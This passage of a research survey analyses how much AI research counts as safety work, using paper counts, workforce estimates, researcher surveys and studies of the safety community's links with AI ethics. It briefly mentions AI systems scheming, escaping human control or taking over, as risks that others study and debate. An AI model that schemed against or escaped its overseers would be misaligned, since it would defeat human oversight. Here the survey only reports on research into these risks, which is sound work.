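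Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used. Almost 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers studied people, 0.8% used evidence from systems in actual use, and 0.4% audited a system. Each of these methods was several times as common in ethics papers, but still appeared in only 5–10% of them. Automated metrics are a sensible way to test whether an attack gets past a model's safeguards, but a poor way to find out whether anyone was hurt.

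### Whose harms count

Silva and Oduro designed their study to test an argument about race. They chose their definition of safety because companies use a similar one in their risk management frameworks. Under most of these frameworks, the company must act if a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control, but not if it discriminates. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. Silva and Oduro argue that such a definition determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as merely bias, and that anti-Black racism should count as a catastrophe. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that in modern Western thought the white, middle-class man is wrongly taken to represent all of humanity.

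They found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that these results are partly due to their rules, which classify most papers about social bias as ethics.

Their better evidence is a set of 254 papers that deal substantially with race, regardless of which class each paper was in. The language model separately recorded whether each abstract described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. Only three abstracts used any safety vocabulary. Some of the other papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers.

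The counts show that researchers treat racial harm as a separate subject from safety, but not why they do. The pattern would appear if Wynter's account were right, but also if researchers sent their work to conferences where reviewers know the subject.

### The 2% estimate

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that only 2% of AI research was about safety. The estimate came from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks research across more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with yearly output up 315%. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with yearly output up 312%. The rest of AI research had also grown, and safety's share was still about 2%.

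ETO's definition of safety research is much broader than the one used in the conference counts. It covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment. It excludes most work on privacy and, ordinarily, research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not qualify.

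ETO's wider definition gives a lower share than the narrow ones, 2% against 6% or more, mostly because the figures cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, 215 of the 22,661 papers in the conference tracker, or 0.9%, were about safety, which is less than ETO's 2% for nearly the same period. The narrow share passed 2% only in 2024. ETO also divides by all AI research, including many applied papers in fields such as medicine, while the conferences concentrate on the methods behind the newest models.

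ETO acknowledges that its estimate is uncertain. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. The team then used keywords and other clues to train a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73% of the articles the classifier labels as safety are actually about safety, and it finds 80% of all safety articles. These errors partly cancel out, so for every 100 articles it labels as safety, there should be about 92 actual safety articles, including those it misses.

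Missed and wrongly included articles may not cancel out across the whole collection, though. ETO measured the error rates on articles it had gathered partly because they might be about safety, and safety articles are much rarer elsewhere. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 AI articles are about safety. The classifier would find 16 of them, but if it also wrongly included 1% of the other 980, it would count about 26 safety articles instead of 20.

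ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024 and suggest a somewhat higher share, a little under 3%. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of them, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. The same release lists nearly 200,000 AI articles on medicine, roughly 10% of the total, which implies about two million AI articles. The safety share is a rough estimate because both percentages are rounded.

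AI safety research has also grown faster in China and India than in the United States. By ETO's count, yearly output rose 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. ETO's coverage of Chinese journals is incomplete, so its total for China is probably too low.

### Broader counts of responsible AI and company research

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six AI conferences. The term covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. The number of these papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but at the four general conferences of the six they made up about 8% of all papers, much the same share as in 2019.

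The highest figures come from counting only papers by leading developers and universities. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, including work on products after release. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors came from each institution, they found that such research made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

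| Count | Papers covered | What counts | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | The most capable models and misalignment | Language model | 0.3%, rising to 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Much the same, including misuse and catastrophe | Language model, two readings | 0.5%, rising to 6.4% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Also robustness, explainability and bias | Classifier based on staff judgements | About 2% |
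| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2019–2025 | Also privacy, fairness and transparency | Keywords | About 8% at general conferences, flat |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability before and after release | Language model | 16% for companies, 12% for universities |

### How much of the rise is relabelling

The flat line in Stanford HAI's data could mean that researchers are doing much the same kind of work as before, on new systems and under a new name. If so, the narrow counts may be a poor measure of how far mainstream AI development has absorbed safety research.

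Take a researcher who spent 2020 finding ways to fool image classifiers and now finds ways to fool chatbots. Under Silva and Oduro's rules the old papers count as reliability and the new ones as safety. The target has changed but the purpose may not have. As language models took over machine learning, this rule alone would have pushed the safety share up. Stanford HAI's figures fit that explanation. Papers on security and safety roughly quadrupled, from 162 in 2019 to 641 in 2025, while the three main conferences grew 4.5-fold. (Keywords can miss new vocabulary, so the real growth may have been faster.)

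Some alignment-training research may be done for its commercial value rather than for safety, and some interpretability research out of curiosity about how models work. Safety's share has grown even without these two subjects. Of the 1,282 safety papers in 2025, about 417 were on understanding models. Even if all 398 alignment-training papers from the six years had appeared in 2025, removing both groups would leave about 467 papers, or 2.3% of all AI papers that year. That is nearly five times safety's share in 2020, when both subjects were included. But much of the remaining research is attack and defence work on language models, where the change of target matters most.

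The classifying models are also given only titles and abstracts, where authors promote their work. A sentence about catastrophic misuse is easy to add and may be enough to change a paper's class. A useful check would be to delete such sentences and classify the papers again.

Some of the work is certainly new, since nobody in 2019 was red-teaming chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people. Many more researchers now write about the safety of language models, but nobody has measured how many of them changed their research goals.

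### Unpublished work and safer systems

Company research is the largest gap in these counts. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. The counts leave out safety research that companies keep private, but companies also keep other research private, so safety's true share could be higher or lower than the measured one. The counts can also miss public work. For example, the collection has no usable record of Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

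More safety papers do not necessarily mean safer systems. Safety papers rely heavily on automated metrics, and Ren and colleagues showed that a better score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model is more capable. For example, TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability about as strongly as SAT maths scores correlate with ACT maths scores.

Researchers also publish little about what happens once people are using a product. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Only about six company papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm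 themselves. A keyword search will miss some papers, but outside researchers mostly can't see companies' records of how people use their products.

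## How many people work on safety, and what other AI researchers think of it

In 2025 the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, according to Stephen McAleese, who compiles lists of safety organisations. His earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, came to about 400 in 2022. In both totals, two people working half-time on safety count as one.

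| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese himself puts the growth of technical staff at 21% a year, using a curve fitted to his estimates for every year since 2010.

He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at the number of safety staff at each one, based on its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. The technical list for 2025 has about 70 entries, ranging from the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, to several organisations with one. Readers who knew the organisations told him that some figures were too low and others too high. He listed 10 people at Russell's centre at Berkeley, but someone who works there put the technical staff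 at about 18. He listed 25 at a Cambridge institute, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. For past years, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff, so DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are counted from 2010, the year the company began. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look too slow. The doubling since 2022 overstates growth, because part of it comes from a longer list of organisations.

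AI as a whole has probably grown faster than the dedicated safety organisations. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, although many of them are not researchers. One of McAleese's readers estimated that research on AI capabilities grew 30–40% a year. If that is roughly right, people at dedicated safety organisations have become a smaller fraction of everyone in AI research. Yet safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose from 0.7% to 6.1% over the same four years, most likely because people outside McAleese's list write most of the safety papers.

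### What a list of organisations misses

McAleese can count only groups that outsiders recognise as doing safety work. He agreed with a reader that his list leaves out people who consider themselves language-model researchers and split their time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods.

This becomes a bigger problem as mainstream AI development absorbs safety work. If a company dissolves its safety team of 20 after teaching 200 product engineers to spend a tenth of their time on the same work, it does as much safety work as before, but the count falls by 20. The count would fall by the same amount if the company sacked the team and taught nobody. Such a list therefore records less of the safety work as absorption succeeds, and a falling count could mean either that the work has spread to other teams or that it has stopped.

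In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found some evidence that ordinary developers use safety methods in their work. At frontier companies, researchers test new safety ideas, and other staff build those ideas into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill the second kind of job largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A list of safety organisations will mostly miss these engineers, and the interviews don't show how many there are.

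Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of how much work gets done. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that AI agents had "completely changed" their work in three years and that the agents now built entire features. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. A team could therefore do more safety research with the same number of staff or fewer.

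### Who pays for training

People often enter dedicated safety research through fellowships, which depend heavily on charitable funding. MATS, one such fellowship, says it could not run its upcoming programmes without funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy.

The fellowships also serve as long job trials. Employers told MATS that their own experience of working with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's, was better evidence than credentials, interviews or publications. Some thought a three-month project was still too short to show whether a fellow could work independently. Employers were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise, so they hired people who needed little supervision and turned away promising juniors.

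MATS has an interest in finding that fellowships matter, and it chose whom to interview. But a shortage of supervisors is plausible in a field that had a few hundred people in 2022, and it would limit how fast the field could grow with more donations. Training is also one way in which safety research remains separate from the rest of AI development, because a company that needs more ordinary engineers can hire them from universities and competitors without a charity training them first.

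Two of the same donors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also paid for the best-known surveys of what AI researchers think about safety.

### Do AI researchers want more safety research?

Those surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with 2016. The group writes to authors at leading AI conferences and gives most questions to only a random part of the sample, so the numbers in the last column are smaller than the numbers of replies.

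| Survey | Whom it covered | Replies | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | 49% of 167 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | 68% of 263 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | 70% of 1,329 |

The rise from 49% to 68% is too large to be chance, even with only 167 answers in 2016. It also came before ChatGPT's release, since the 2022 survey closed that August. The further rise to 70% is within the margin of error.

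Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019 and published the results in 2021. They wrote to 2,652 people, and 524 (20%) took part. A strong majority wanted safety research to have a higher priority, so opinion may have shifted well before 2022.

Three in ten researchers in the 2023 survey did not ask for more AI safety research, but TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the group's lead researcher, summarized the result by saying that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".

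AI Impacts defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, beyond any reduction that comes from making them more capable. Its examples included interpretability, long-term existential risk, formal verification and policy research. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about measuring and reducing bias. This addition brought the definition closer to AI ethics but made no significant difference to the answers. Researchers may approve of both kinds of work about equally, or they may answer based on what "AI safety" already means to them more than on the examples.

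If the second explanation is right, comparisons over time are less reliable than the nearly identical wording suggests. Respondents in 2016 might have associated the term with Bostrom's book or the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*, while those in 2023 might have thought of stopping a chatbot from giving instructions for a bomb. Respondents were also judging priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and the current level had risen. Someone who still wanted the same total amount of safety research should have become less likely to ask for more, so the rise in approval is, if anything, more impressive than it looks.

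### How worried they are

In 2023 the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The median in Zhang's survey was 2%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents put the chance of something that bad at 10% or more. In a smaller 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

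Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. People in the safety community are also much more worried than the average AI researcher. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

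These percentages are rough. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but they have no special skill at forecasting. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how large the danger is, though they are good evidence that many researchers do not dismiss it.

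O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for such probabilities. They argue that the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories.

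| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, though, because a person can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news. The two groups of researchers seem to agree about the order of their worries. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, its respondents also put misinformation first, and 86% said it called for substantial or extreme concern. When the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals came seventh.

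The share of researchers in O'Donovan's survey who worry most about AI safety ranges from 3% to more than 20%, depending on which categories count as safety. Adding alignment and control to existential risk gives up to 7.4%. Including unspecified safety fears, superintelligent or sentient systems, and loss of human agency brings the total to as much as 12%. Also including malicious use, as Bengio and colleagues do, would raise it to as much as 22.6%. The true totals are probably a little lower, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

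Opinion may also have shifted since 2023. That year, AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The difference may reflect growing alarm or the wording of the questions, since slowing development of the most capable systems is a narrower proposal than slowing all AI progress.

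### Who doesn't answer

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't reply. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that people unconcerned about AI risk were less likely to have opened the invitation. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied. If 70% of respondents wanted safety prioritised more, but only 40% of non-respondents did, the share in the whole group would be about 45%, short of a majority. Nothing suggests that the two groups differ by 30 points, but with a 15% response rate, the survey can't rule it out.

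AI Impacts tried to prevent such a bias by paying people, typically $50, and by describing the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. Its *FAQ* says that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Its best evidence against bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, so committed safety advocates cannot have produced that figure. However, this check doesn't cover the question about priorities, and it provides no direct evidence about people who never opened the invitation.

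Some groups were less likely to answer the survey. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average, though Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

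O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate. They invited 99,516 people who had posted preprints online and report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the analysis covers 4.3%. The researchers offered no payment and say the survey probably attracted people interested in such questions. Of their respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the results represent academics better than the people who build the most capable models.

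Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought funding from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk, might have influenced how AI Impacts framed its extinction questions. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any donor. That fairly answers the charge of bending the results, but it doesn't explain why the survey has several questions about extinction. The group's better defence is that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and someone needed to check.

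### Approval and work

Researchers can approve of safety research without sharing the fears that led others to start it. In 2023, 55% of the researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% in 2022.

AI researchers can approve of safety research without wanting to do it. AI Impacts gave some of its survey respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% rated this as a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some may have thought it was too early to make progress, or preferred to leave a hard problem to someone else.

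The question about priorities was about what society should do, so respondents could answer "more" without committing to do anything themselves. In the year when 70% of respondents gave that answer, 1.5% of papers at the three main conferences were about safety under the narrow definition. Respondents may still have been sincere, just as a physicist can sincerely want more cancer research without working on it.

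## Studies of the safety community and its divisions

Many AI researchers want more safety research but do not do it themselves. For years, a small group of people who knew one another well did much of it. Several studies have examined how this group forms its views, whom its members work with, and how their work relates to older kinds of engineering. These studies help to show which parts of safety research the rest of the field has adopted.

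### A community with its own institutions

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the people worried about existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community's main ideas came from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

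They use an imaginary computer science student in the United States to illustrate how these fit together. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future, and decides to make a career of reducing its risks. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. By then the community has influenced most of her major career decisions, and she is in a position to influence what her employer builds.

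Ahmed and colleagues attribute the community's growing influence partly to money, including a large sum in 2022 from the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt within the year. They also point to the spread of its members through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which lets them keep influencing public debate whatever happens to any one donor. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) add the example of Yoshua Bengio, who became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio had once nearly dismissed the problem of AI safety, which suggests that the community also gained influence by persuading established scientists.

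Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes close ties between safety researchers, their funders and AI companies. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of very advanced AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has hired from Coefficient Giving and from the companies whose models it tests. Researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco area often share offices, friends and partners. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

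Many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. A job in alignment is not enough to join the Alignment Forum; a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. In 2023 David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

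Speed is a better reason for safety researchers to post their work on forums instead of submitting it to conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is "like three years in the rest of the world". Other machine-learning researchers also post papers online before review, and many find the reviewing poor. But most of a forum's readers have chosen to be there, so a paper posted there may never get the sceptical reviewer that a conference would have assigned.

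### Do they all think alike?

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) lists Ahmed and colleagues among the scholars who have criticised the community for encouraging people to think alike and for excluding outsiders. These criticisms matter because agreement between experts is good evidence only if they reached their views separately. If fifty researchers took their view of AI from the same few writers, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those writers' opinions.

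Some members share this concern. aog, in *aog's Shortform*, a forum post, calls people's views on advanced AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through friends and popular writing more than through independent reasoning. Eric Drexler, who had already objected to the way his colleagues in Oxford imagined superintelligence, makes a more specific complaint. Drexler writes that safety researchers assume, in a way that "approaches dogma", that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Animals evolved through a struggle to survive and reproduce, and AI systems did not. (Omohundro's argument about drives doesn't need evolution, but it does need the system to pursue goals.)

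Shared assumptions can also affect how researchers interpret their experiments. Transformer reports on a paper that compares studies of scheming by AI systems with attempts to teach language to apes about fifty years ago. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. People who already expect AI to go rogue may likewise see scheming in behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern and calls for stricter experiments for that reason.

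*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with 17 safety experts, is the best evidence against the charge of uniformity. Many of the experts thought the main danger was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers met more opposition to the standard views than they had expected. The sample is too small to measure how common dissent is, but it does show that someone can disagree and still count as an expert in the community. On the other hand, a LessWrong post of the introduction to Ahmed and colleagues' paper drew three comments, all about how hard it was to read or whose paper it was.

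Ahmed and colleagues also did not study other communities in depth, and almost nobody has studied the AI ethics community in this way. Academics in any small field tend to know one another, review one another's papers and depend on the same funders. The safety community may be unusually closed, but nobody has shown this by comparing it with another community.

Like-minded people who judge one another's work need ways to catch mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could score research against the code on a three-level scale. Navaie also sets out four levels of disclosure, to reconcile openness with the need to keep hazardous or commercially sensitive details private.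 The code would make claims of safety easier for other people to check, though it would not certify any system as safe.

Navaie tested ten alignment papers against some of the criteria. Nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. The test is also rather harsh, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, though researchers can arrange an outside audit before they publish. The pilot included no ordinary machine-learning papers, so it doesn't show that safety researchers check their work less than other machine-learning researchers do. Navaie argues that they should check it more, because their mistakes could do more harm. Anyone who adopts the code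 alone will publish more slowly than people who ignore it, which Navaie treats as a problem for institutions to solve together.

### Who works with whom

AI safety and AI ethics both try to prevent harm from AI, but specialists in one rarely write papers with specialists in the other. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They sorted authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers. Then they built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had written one together.

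Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, here the share of collaborations that stay within safety or within ethics. It was 83.1%, compared with about 50% if safety and ethics authors mixed at random.

That description is too broad, because the figure seems to leave out every link to a mixed author, and 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. The evidence is in the paper's homophily rates, which are 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Suppose there are 100 links within safety. Then about 36 links must join safety to ethics, and about 77 must lie within ethics. Of these 213 links, 177, or 83.1%, stay on one side, which matches the headline figure without counting any links to mixed authors. So the study shows that the specialists on each side mostly keep to themselves, while half of the regular authors have written something that touches both subjects. However,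 one stray ethics keyword in one paper is enough to make a safety author count as mixed, and only 9.5% of the papers are themselves mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the people who connect the two sides. For pairs of safety and ethics authors who had never worked together, they found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors. To see what would happen by chance, they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors while keeping the network the same.

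| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. It does depend on a few, since the top 1% is only about 46 authors. But the dependence is nearly as great when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, so most of it comes from the shape of the network, where a few prolific people connect everyone else, and little of it from the split between safety and ethics. The last row of the table is better evidence of a division, and it shows a moderate one.

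Because co-authorship can't show whether researchers read each other's work, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from safety laboratories. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field's arguments and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. Of these papers, 95.4% scored low on both.

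Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack, arguing, for example, that talk of future extinction hides the harm AI is doing now. But safety papers didn't engage much more with the other field. Four in ten mentioned AI ethics, usually in passing.

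Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scores can't show whether anyone refused. Someone who writes about making an image classifier ignore noise has no particular reason to discuss racial justice. None of the 59 papers that connected the fields was about robustness to attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. The fields connected mainly over whose values an AI system should follow, a question ethicists raise about safety researchers' methods for training systems on people's preferences.

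Researchers in the two fields have practical reasons to meet more often. A safeguard from one field can cause the harm that the other studies, as when filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the two camps are partly caricatures, and the many mixed authors in the network fit that view.

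Differences in method also divide the researchers. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Most agreed that studying people is a valuable way to learn how AI harms them, but technical researchers valued such studies less and worked with other disciplines less often. Technical researchers also complained about their own methods. One interviewee described an "obsession with a single metric", an arbitrary score from 0 to 100. The main obstacles to studying people were lack of time and money and difficulty finding participants.

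Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so technical researchers elsewhere are probably even less interested. Bo and colleagues warn that the field could repeat a mistake from research on explainable AI, where engineers built tools to explain a model's decisions and assumed the explanations would help people use the model well. When researchers eventually tested the tools on people, they found that explanations could lead users to trust the model too much and make worse decisions.

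### Is AI safety a kind of engineering?

Treating AI safety as the latest branch of an old profession could heal these divisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for this approach in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which preceded their study of the two fields. They worry that if people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, researchers who doubt that danger will stay away, and some will resist safety measures they would otherwise support.

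On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked to eleven influential ones, then screened nearly 2,800 results down to 383. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing inside a model, and the third with misspecified systems. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained the work on systems that resist correction and the few papers on existential risk.

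Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard most AI safety research as ordinary engineering. Keeping a learning agent within limits resembles control theory, robustness to noise resembles reliability engineering, and defence against attacks resembles computer security. They conclude that AI safety continues the work that made aircraft and power stations safer, and that extinction is one concern among many.

The review shows that a large technical literature has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence of what the safety community works on, because its results depend heavily on how the search was done. A search for "robust" will find papers on robustness, and the review leaves out the forums where the community does much of its thinking. Machine-learning researchers also wanted their classifiers to cope with noisy data long before anyone called this safety, so the mainstream did not take that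 concern from outsiders.

Safety engineers had meanwhile been working on AI. *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York post by the doctoral student Francis Rhys Ward, describes two groups that both said they worked on "AI safety". The engineers had long experience of real autonomous systems, such as aids for pilots. They set safety requirements for a system, then used testing, verification and expert judgement to gather evidence that it met them. For machine learning, they had worked out what evidence to ask for at each stage, from collecting data to running the finished system. The second group worried about machines more intelligent than people, and about how to give them the right goals. Ward had worked with the engineers and was moving into research on how AI can learn human values. He thought each group could learn from the other, since the engineers knew how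 to gather evidence and the second group had identified the shutdown problem.

By the standards of this older tradition, much of today's technical research is not about safety. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes this criticism of the first *International AI Safety Report*, which defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe follows the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, rules and surroundings. Even after measuring how reliable a model is on its own, one can't say whether it is safe without knowing who will use it and for what.

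Dobbe argues that a more reliable model is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still be dangerous, because a government can use it to persecute a minority. A weather model that often gets the forecast wrong can be part of a safe system, because pilots receive new measurements in flight and know how to deal with surprises. Similarly, he says human feedback training may make a model's answers more reliable but can't by itself justify a claim that the model is safe.

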